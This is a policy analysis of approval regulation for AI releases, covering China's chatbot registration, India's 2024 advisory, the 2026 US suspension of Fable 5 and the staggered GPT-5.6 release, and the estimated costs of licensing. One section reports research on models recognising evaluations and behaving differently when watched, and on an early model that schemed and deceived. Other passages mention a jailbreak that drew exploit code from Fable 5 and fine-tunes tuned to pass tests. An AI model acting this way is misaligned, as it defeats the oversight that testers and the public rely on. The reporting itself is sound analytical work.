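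Investigators disagree most about the FAA's role in approving the Boeing 737 MAX. The House committee's Democratic staff blamed "regulatory capture" and found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for another aircraft. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The committee's senior Republicans emphasised that the FAA had followed its process and relied on assumptions that later needed re-examining, according to AJOT. A 2021 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general supports parts of both accounts. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the system did not make Boeing's delegated staff independent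 enough.

In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted him. Overall, the evidence suggests that Boeing had too much influence over the FAA, but that the FAA would probably have missed the danger of the redesigned MCAS even without favouritism, because the right people did not know about the redesign.

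### Harms that approval prevented

Inquiries into failed approvals leave out the harms that approval prevented. Nobody opens an inquiry when a carmaker fixes a weak seat belt anchorage after a failed test, or abandons a design because it would never pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported that airliners averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Certification is partly responsible for that record, along with pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

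### AI models that recognise tests

Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that AI models can often tell a test from ordinary use. They gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to estimate how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

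There is evidence that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In 2025 Anthropic reported that in about 13% of automated safety test conversations, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal patterns corresponding to this suspicion, it misbehaved more often in some tests. In early 2026 Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model recognised tests so often that the results would have shown little about its real behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international group of experts, concluded that models had come to distinguish tests from real use more often.

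Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat emissions tests, but an AI developer may never have intended its model to recognise tests, so punishing the company would deter less. Unannounced visits would not help either, because the model itself detects the test. The EU's emissions inquiry heard that searching a car's software for defeat devices was impractical because the code was too complex. An AI model's weights are even harder to interpret, although the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that looking inside a model can reveal what its answers do not.

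AI assessors face the other two problems as well. Developers run most tests for dangerous abilities themselves, and an outside assessor may see a different version from the one the public gets. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because of how often it schemed and deceived. Anthropic released a later version after further training, so the findings did not describe the model that customers used.

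The closest equivalent to measuring a car on the road would be to check how a model behaves with real users, or to send it tests that look like ordinary requests. A developer can do this for a model on its own servers, though it has to protect its users' privacy. Nobody can do it systematically for an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

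## Government control of AI releases in China, India and the United States

Governments have begun to control AI releases without waiting for reliable tests. China has reviewed public AI services since 2023. In March 2024 India demanded that companies get permission before releasing untested models, but it dropped the demand two weeks later. In the summer of 2026 the United States took one company's best models off the market and slowed the release of another's.

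### China's registration system

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, which took effect on 15 August. A company needs a security assessment and a registration if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers nearly every chatbot open to the public. The measures do not apply to models that a company uses only internally or for research.

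The company applies to the CAC's office in its province with its own assessment of the service, its test questions and a list of blocked keywords. Officials there review the documents and test the model with questions. The national CAC then does its own review and makes the final decision.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document on what the company must test. It lists 31 risks in five groups, including discrimination, violations of privacy, and content that threatens state power. The company must write at least 2,000 questions that cover all the risks and test the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

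A model could pass that test by refusing to answer anything sensitive, so the company also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first bank and no more than 5% of a sample from the second, which contains acceptable questions on subjects such as Chinese history and culture. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025 and kept much the same approach.

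These are the clearest pass marks any government has set for AI models, and they show that a regulator can write a numerical test. But they mostly cover what a chatbot says, especially about politics. The document mentions dangers such as help with malware and biological weapons but sets no pass mark for them.

The Chinese system also has a lighter procedure for companies that build a service on an already registered model, for example by sending their users' questions to it. These companies only have to register with the local office. The table shows the totals that the CAC has announced.

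| Date | Services with full registration | Services with the lighter local registration |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 117 | not announced |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |

The CAC completed 446 full registrations in 2025, or about 37 a month. The FCC's certifiers approved about 75 times as many radio devices in 2023. China's totals count services, not models, and one company may register several services. They also exclude failed or abandoned applications.

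Full registration usually takes several months. In July 2024 a company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that it had failed at first without a clear explanation, asked its competitors for advice, and passed on the second attempt. If four months is typical, Little's law implies that about 150 applications are in progress at any time. The first public chatbots took longer to release. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, five and a half months later, although the government was still writing the rules for most of that time.

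After an important update to a registered chatbot, a Chinese developer must repeat its own safety assessment. The developer therefore makes the first decision about a change, as carmakers do for software under UN Regulation 156. This helps explain how Chinese developers can update their chatbots often without overwhelming the regulator.

Officials can also delay a service for reasons unrelated to its test results. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the CAC had held up AI features from Apple and Alibaba because of trade tensions with the United States.

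### India's permission rule

In an advisory on 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was still under test or unreliable. They also had to label such models as fallible and report on their compliance within 15 days. The advisory followed a dispute over Google's Gemini, which had given an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi that ministers considered unlawful.

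The ministry did not define "unreliable", name an office to handle applications or set a time limit for decisions. The rule could have covered every large language model, since they all make mistakes. Lawyers also doubted that an advisory could create a duty to seek permission. Investors and founders objected at once, and on 4 March the minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the rule was for large platforms, not start-ups.

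On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the requirements for permission and a report but kept the one for labels. There is no public record of any company applying for permission, or of the rule keeping any model off the market, so India's case can't be used to judge how approval works in practice. It does show that a government may quickly retreat from universal licensing when it has not prepared tests, staff or a definition of what needs approval.

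### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Trump administration had opposed regulation of AI developers, but then began work on an executive order about the security risks. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the order was delayed for weeks by disagreement over how strict and how mandatory it should be.

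Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer would jointly choose those partners, so that companies running critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences before attackers had the same tools.

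An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick. The 30 days in the final order end when the trusted partners get the model. Fenwick notes that the public usually gets it later, so the full delay can be longer.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This stops officials from relying on that part of the order to create a licence, but it does not limit their powers under other laws, such as export controls. The wording is therefore narrower than Fenwick's reading, which is that it bars officials from turning the review into a licence.

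The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order did not define a covered frontier model or provide new funding. It also warned that coverage could have gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or reviewers had too little time. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that the order had the right structure for a regulatory system but mistakenly left it voluntary.

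### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

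The department's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

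Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them, and that every model tested could write the demonstration. If so, the suspension did not deprive attackers of any ability they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but another company could easily check the result. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would stop nearly all their new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

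On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fable 5 had been available for three days before customers lost access for almost 19 days.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, staff of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

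Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including detecting and addressing security risks proactively, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for their research. Developers usually negotiate such terms before a release, but Anthropic accepted them while its best product was off the market.

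The suspension was closer to a recall than to premarket approval, because the model was already on sale. A car regulator that orders a recall normally has to identify the fault and let the maker respond, and the maker can keep selling its other models to any customer. Anthropic said it supported a power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent and fair process that Congress had set out in law and that was based on technical facts.

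### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing its next model, GPT-5.6, during the suspension. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked it to give the model first to a small group of partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios's source said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

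On 26 June OpenAI began a limited preview of three versions of GPT-5.6, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI wrote that it had limited the preview at the US government's request and had told officials who the partners were. The administration would approve customers case by case, and its criteria were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

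The delay also affected Terra and Luna, which were cheaper and less capable than Sol. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, a model already on sale, at half the price. Customers who only wanted similar performance for less money therefore had to wait too. A rule based on capability would have allowed Terra's release unless reviewers had a specific reason to doubt its safeguards.

CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026), and OpenAI announced that all three versions would launch on 9 July. The limited preview therefore lasted 13 days, about as long as Sam Altman had told his staff to expect.

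### The choice of early users and the unpublished framework

Before the summer, Anthropic chose the organisations in Project Glasswing, and OpenAI chose the members of Daybreak, a similar programme. The US government took over those decisions in July, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. The White House maintained that taking part was voluntary.

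Control over early access also matters to companies that do not develop AI. A bank that gets a powerful model weeks before its rivals can find and repair flaws in its software sooner. It can also start using the model for ordinary work, which gives it a commercial advantage unrelated to security.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. They previewed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release it. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with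 foreign governments.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open-weight models. Chinese developers, which publish many of the strongest open models, would probably not volunteer for an American review anyway. But the exemption focuses government scrutiny on models that it could later have developers shut down, while open-weight models, which nobody can recall, go unreviewed.

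### The deadline for hiring auditors

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In October, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump had then created a task force of that name. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

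The accord had no deadlines, but the task force and the companies agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company must hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

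The White House published these dates on 3 December, which gave the companies four weeks to find an auditor. The commitments remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. They also let each company choose its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. Few organisations have audited a frontier developer, so six companies looking for auditors at the same time may have to share them or turn to accounting and consulting firms with little experience of AI. A deadline for publishing findings would put more pressure on the companies than a deadline for signing a contract.

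### Voluntary cooperation or de facto licensing

The White House denies that it approves AI releases. After the report of a green light for GPT-5.6, an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official cited the executive order and described all testing and meetings as voluntary.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* rejects this account. It argues that the government's steps together have the effect of a licence, though no single step created one, because the government now sets the standard, chooses the early users and influences the release date. It describes the suspension of Fable 5 as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI agreed to the request about GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

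The centre is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of Trump. Adam Conner wrote both its article and the October one, so they count as one opinion. But the facts he relies on are not in dispute. OpenAI and Altman both said publicly that they were limiting the launch because the government had asked, and Altman called it "bad news". Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the order of 12 June, they would be the clearest sign that a company could not safely refuse.

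The official's statement is correct about the law. Congress has given the Commerce Department wide powers over exports, but no statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing an AI model. Senator Adam Schiff has therefore proposed one in the MONITOR Act. But it is hard to accept that what happened in June and July was "voluntary", because a developer with a model as capable as Mythos had good reason to treat a request as an order.

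Yet the American arrangement also fell short of licensing in one respect, because it gave officials much of the power of a licensing authority without the duties that normally come with it. A carmaker that applies for type approval knows the requirements in advance, receives reasons for a refusal and can appeal. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, and the government had no deadline for its decision.

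### Delay and disruption in each case

| Case | What the government did | Delay or disruption |
|---|---|---|
| China, since 2023 | Reviewed public services before launch | Usually several months |
| India, March 2024 | Demanded permission for untested models | In force for 14 days; no known refusal |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Suspended a model already on sale | Almost 19 days without access |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Suspended a model already with selected partners | 14 days for the first organisations to regain access |
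| GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 | Asked for a limited preview | 13 days before general release |

The American delays were short compared with those for other products, such as medical devices in Europe, whose makers typically wait more than a year for a certificate. But frontier models lose their lead within months, so two or three weeks can be a noticeable part of the period in which a developer can charge the most. The disruption to customers also depends on how much warning they get. OpenAI's customers waited for a model they had never had, whereas companies that had already built Fable 5 into their products lost it on a Friday evening with no notice.

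The American review times come from a handful of models that had the full attention of senior officials. CAISI has too small a budget to give every model that kind of attention. Review in China takes several months, which is a better guide to how long a routine system would take. However, Chinese reviewers mainly check content and would probably need more time to test for dangerous abilities.

### Predictability and the advantage to large companies

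China's rules are the most predictable of the three, because a company can read the pass marks and practise on its own questions before applying. But the regulator also asks its own questions, and a company that fails may have to guess why, as the Hangzhou company's experience shows. A regulator can keep its questions secret and still publish the standard, the timetable and its reasons for a refusal.

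The United States kept most of these secret too. The benchmark is classified, the framework is unpublished, and the letter about Fable 5 did not describe the fault. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic" and suggested that it might preview how the order would work. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June some in the industry wanted a return to the kind of regulation that President Biden had favoured. Many of them had welcomed Trump's promise to remove it. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would have to consider the risk of the government switching off its models again.

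Keeping the framework secret favours large developers, who have seen it and can afford to keep experts in Washington. Small developers cannot prepare for a test they have never seen, though their models may be too weak to be covered. In China, the cost of preparing question banks and repeating applications is also harder for small companies to bear. The lighter procedure helps them only if they build on a registered model, which makes them customers of the companies that could afford full registration.

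The American controls did more direct harm to the largest developers than to anyone else. Anthropic could not sell its best product for almost three weeks, while smaller rivals and the makers of open Chinese models kept selling theirs. The clear beneficiaries were the 100 or so organisations that got Mythos 5 back early. The Center for American Progress worries that a government could deliberately favour some users, for example by secretly giving one political party a new model before an election and withholding it from the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out under an unpublished process.

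### Whether the controls made anyone safer

One way the American controls could have improved safety is by leading to better safeguards. Anthropic added a classifier because of the suspension, but it targeted a single technique that the company said gave attackers nothing new. For GPT-5.6, Axios reported testing and meetings, but no faults found by CAISI or changes made by OpenAI. If the tests found no faults, that would be reassuring about the model, but it would not show that the delay prevented any harm.

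The second is time for defenders. If banks and hospitals can use a model to find and repair flaws before attackers get it, even two weeks might prevent serious attacks. To measure this, researchers would need to know how many flaws the early users repaired and how many of those attackers would otherwise have exploited. The first number is probably in the early users' records, but nobody can observe the second. A few weeks without a major attack after a release would not reveal it, because most flaws never lead to one.

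China has a longer record of reviewing releases, but the effects are no easier to measure. Its reviewers have probably made chatbots more cautious about politics, which is the main aim of the rules. It is harder to tell whether they have also reduced fraud, discrimination or other harm to users, because all public chatbots there go through the same review, so there is no similar group to compare them with. A government could learn more by choosing at random which comparable releases to delay, as the researchers did with pollution audits in Gujarat. But there are too few frontier models for that, and officials would be reluctant to hold models back at random.

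## Calculating the cost of licensing every AI model

No government has required approval for every AI model, so there is no record of what it costs. An estimate has to combine a theory of what approval achieves with the number of models, how long each review takes and the value of what the review delays.

### What approval achieves in theory

Daniel Carpenter, who studied the effect of deadlines on FDA drug reviews, also developed much of the theory of approval regulation. *Protection Without Capture* (2004) describes a regulator that does not know how good a product is and learns as test results arrive. Each result depends partly on chance, so the regulator waits until it is confident enough to approve. It can approve later, whereas withdrawing an approval is difficult and embarrassing. Some delay is therefore needed to learn about the product, even if no official is slow or lazy.

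In Carpenter's model, the first company in a market tends to get a faster decision than later ones, because patients press harder for a first treatment than for a fifth. Fast approvals for established companies therefore do not by themselves prove that those companies have captured the regulator.

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), by Carpenter and Michael Ting, also models the company's choices. The company knows more about the product than the regulator, and it decides whether to test further, apply or give up. The regulator can only accept or refuse. A company that expects to be refused unless it has good evidence has a reason to run tests, and it may drop a bad design before applying.

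The regulator can make two kinds of error, approving a bad product or rejecting a good one. A stricter standard makes the first less likely and the second more likely. Officials have more reason to fear the first error, because victims of a bad product can complain, but few people notice a good product that never went on sale.

Approval can also help companies by making buyers more confident, as Carpenter, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff argued in *Approval Regulation and Endogenous Consumer Confidence* (2010). Suppose that half the products in a market are worth $100 each to a buyer, the other half cause $60 of damage each, and buyers cannot tell them apart. The average product is worth $20, so at a price of $40 nobody buys anything and the good products fail along with the bad. Suppose a regulator then keeps out 80% of the bad products and, by mistake, 10% of the good ones. The average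 product on sale is now worth about $71, so people buy at $40.

This argument fits frontier AI less well, because a buyer's caution protects only the buyer. *Certified Safe* points out that large-scale harms would fall on the wider public, while developers and users would get most of the benefits. The case for requiring approval of frontier models therefore depends more on screening out dangerous ones and making developers test. *Certified Safe* also expects approval to make developers share safety information that they now keep private. But it warns that a developer could report false results, and that the burden on small companies might be prohibitive without subsidies.

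### How many models there are

Hugging Face has the best public count of AI models. The number of its public model repositories, the folders in which users publish models, grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*. That is a rate of about 2,500 a day, or 909,000 a year. The total had passed 3 million by the end of November, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

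Most of these models build on someone else's. Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 derivatives by the summer, and users were adding 180 to 210 a day, according to the company's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research. At that rate, users would add about 70,000 a year to this one family of models. Many come from small groups and individuals who fine-tune, compress or repackage large developers' models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) describes this layer of intermediaries.

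Some derivatives barely differ from the original. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format that lets people run compressed models on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of them. A licensing law could exempt plain conversions, but someone would have to check that they were plain.

Few people use most of these models. In the summer, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). That 1.5% is about 44,000 repositories. A regulator could save a lot of work by ignoring unpopular models, which would make sense for risks that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. It would work badly for risks such as help with weapons or hacking, because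 one download by the wrong person is enough to cause harm.

The calculations below assume that 100,000 models a year would need review, about one in nine of the new repositories, which allows generously for exemptions. They leave out models that companies run privately or offer only through their own servers, which Hugging Face's figures don't include.

There are far fewer frontier models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations. Developers announced about two a month during 2024. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. The calculations assume 30 frontier models a year. Under a fixed compute threshold, that number and the regulator's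 workload could rise quickly. *Certified Safe* names this as one of the main threats to its scheme.

### How long a serious review takes

No regulator has published the staff time it spends on an AI model, but some assessors have given enough detail to estimate theirs. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 140 staff-days, and covered only how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI took six people four months, or about 440 staff-days. The FAA's review of the redesigned Boeing 737 MAX took more than 60,000 hours, or 7,500 eight-hour days.

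A full review of a frontier model would need separate teams for hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control and the strength of the safeguards. The assumed effort is 1,000 staff-days, about seven times METR's. For an ordinary model it is 20 staff-days, or one person working for a month. That is enough to run standard tests, try to bypass the safeguards and write up the results, but not to do original research.

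The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a costing of CAISI's work in May 2026. It assumes that a government specialist earns $195,200, the top step of the highest ordinary federal grade in Washington, and costs about $350,000 a year in total. IFP acknowledges that this rate is too low for senior researchers and too high for administrators. At 220 working days a year, a staff-day costs about $1,590, so a review taking 20 staff-days costs about $31,800 and one taking 1,000 costs about $1.6 million.

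### What CAISI can afford

CAISI has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to IFP. That total combines $10 million from Congress with $5 million from a federal technology fund, which is half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spreading over two years. Federal Budget IQ reports that the spending agreement allows "up to" $10 million, so the amount from Congress is a maximum.

IFP's costing adds one support worker for every six to ten specialists and 10% for other overheads, then adds 10% of the resulting total for contracts and 8% for computing. On those assumptions, $15 million pays for about 29 reviewers. If they did nothing else, they could complete about six frontier reviews a year at 1,000 staff-days each. CAISI also has to develop tests and standards, study foreign models and advise other agencies, so it could complete fewer.

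Several organisations have estimated what CAISI should get instead.

| Source | Annual budget |
|---|---|
| CAISI's funding in 2026 | about $15 million |
| IFP's limited version | $26 million |
| The president's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's fully equipped version | $84 million |
| The Federation of American Scientists' "CAISI+" | $67–155 million |
| Third Way | at least $100 million |

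IFP's larger figure covers all the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI. The smaller one would pay for basic tests and standards. IFP also calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match the share of Britain's budget that goes to its AI Security Institute.

FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* adds $155–275 million in set-up costs, because its version of CAISI would have its own high-security computing facilities. Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026), written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, argues that the current budget is too small to assess models systematically. All three organisations want a larger CAISI, so their estimates may be too high. But none of them budgets for reviewing every model, so licensing them all would cost more than any figure in the table.

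In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation permits spending but does not provide the money. Congress has not settled the 2027 budget, and the temporary law funding the government expires on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

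### How many reviewers each system needs

The number of reviewers needed is the number of models multiplied by the staff-days per review, divided by the days each reviewer works in a year. Reviewing 100,000 ordinary models at 20 staff-days each takes 2 million staff-days, or about 9,090 reviewers working 220 days a year. Reviewing 30 frontier models at 1,000 staff-days each takes 30,000 staff-days, or about 136 reviewers.

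The table varies the assumptions. The last column counts only the reviewers, at IFP's $350,000 each.

| Assumed workload | Reviewers | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every new public model (909,000), 20 days each | 82,600 | $28.9 billion |
| 100,000 models, 20 days each | 9,090 | $3.2 billion |
| 100,000 models, 2 days each | 909 | $318 million |
| 100,000 models, automated tests, 1% sent to specialists | 136 | $48 million |
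| 30 frontier models, 140 days each | 19 | $6.7 million |
| 30 frontier models, 1,000 days each | 136 | $48 million |
| 30 frontier models, 7,500 days each | 1,023 | $358 million |

The FDA had about 2,300 people reviewing drugs in the early 2000s. Licensing every AI model at 20 days a review would take about four times as many reviewers, all with enough expertise in AI models that AI companies would want to hire them. Under IFP's assumptions, support staff, computing and contracts would raise the annual cost from $3.2 billion to about $4.6 billion, roughly 300 times CAISI's current budget.

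By comparison, a government could easily afford to license frontier models. With the same additions, 136 reviewers would cost about $70 million a year, close to IFP's $84 million estimate for a fully equipped CAISI. IFP's figure already covers other work, so it wouldn't necessarily cover licensing too.

Both systems also need spare capacity to keep queues short. If reviewers are busy 80% of the time, the frontier system needs about 170 people and the universal one about 11,400. If each of the 30 frontier models were updated every month and each update took 50 staff-days to check, the regulator would need another 82 reviewers. A rule that let developers make routine updates without a new review would remove much of that work.

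Private assessors would move the cost off the government's budget but would not reduce the staff-days needed. Sexton thinks the developer-funded independent verification organisations (IVOs) proposed in recent bills could shield decisions from the White House. But he points out that under the current proposals the Secretary of Commerce would still control releases, which would delay enforcement and expose it to political pressure. He also sees a risk that badly designed IVOs would approve models without proper scrutiny.

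### How far automated testing reduces the work

The fourth row of the table shows how automation reduces the number of reviewers needed. It assumes that a computer runs a standard set of tests on all 100,000 models, a person spends about 50 minutes (a tenth of a day) on each result, and specialists spend 20 days on each of the 1% that look suspicious. This would take 136 reviewers, the same number as the frontier system. If the tests flagged 10% of the models, it would take about 950.

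Automated tests would have to be very accurate to keep the number of flagged models so low. Suppose that ten of the 100,000 models are dangerous, and that the tests catch nine of them but wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones. Specialists would then examine about 1,009 models to find nine dangerous ones. Each dangerous model caught would cost about $5.3 million. That would be worth paying if a small model could help someone cause a disaster, but not if the worst it could do was write convincing spam.

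The assumption that the tests catch nine out of ten is probably optimistic. Someone releasing a dangerous fine-tune could run the published tests at home and adjust the model until it passed, and the people the system is meant to stop are the most likely to do this. Keeping the tests secret would help, but hundreds of thousands of applicants would see the results and could learn from them.

Automation saves less on frontier models. IFP notes that a test suite can run for years before it needs a major update, so most of the engineering work comes at the start. But finding the tools and instructions that bring out a model's highest abilities takes experimentation. Evaluators also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem, guessed the answer or failed because the question was faulty. AI systems can do part of this reading, though the regulator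 would need to check those systems too.

### What companies would pay to comply

Reviewers' time is only the regulator's part of the cost. Companies also have to prepare documents, run tests and keep records. The best-known estimates of companies' costs concern the EU's AI Act, and their meaning has been disputed.

In 2021 the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies studied the proposed Act for the European Commission. They estimated that meeting all the requirements would add about €29,000, or 17%, to the cost of a high-risk AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, if the company did none of the work already. The Commission's own impact assessment put the supplier's cost lower, at €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. At IFP's rate for a government specialist, the amount for verification would pay for two to five days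 of work, far fewer than the 20 days assumed above.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used the study to estimate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It also calculated that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system. Researchers at CEPS replied that these estimates treated the maximum cost as typical. The 17% applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements, and only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5–15% of all AI systems. Much of the €400,000 was the cost of setting up a quality management system, which many companies already have and can use for all their products.

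CEPS had the stronger argument about the AI Act, though it was defending its own study. Under universal licensing, however, the higher figure of €29,000 would be more realistic for many applicants. A student who publishes a fine-tuned model, for example, has no quality management system and does not already do any of the paperwork. If 100,000 developers a year each paid that amount, the total would be €2.9 billion, compared with €600–700 million at the Commission's lower figure.

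Such costs would far exceed what many of these models cost to make. The hospital's fine-tune in the earlier example took about 6.3 × 10^19 operations. If a rented AI chip performs about 10^18 operations an hour in practice and costs $2.50 an hour, the computing cost about $160. A 20-day review would cost 200 times as much.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the value it delays plus the cost of carrying it out:

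p × q × H > B × d + F

Here p is the chance that the model would cause serious harm if nobody reviewed it, q is the chance that the review prevents that harm, and H is the size of the harm in dollars. B is the model's value to society for each month it is available, d is the delay in months, and F is the fee, which is assumed to equal the cost of the reviewers' time.

B should include the benefit to users as well as the developer's profit, but only what the new model adds to those already on sale. Little is lost in a month without the latest model if last month's model is nearly as good. Likewise, p and H should cover only harm that other models would not have made possible. For example, if Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, H for the suspension was close to zero.

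#### A small model

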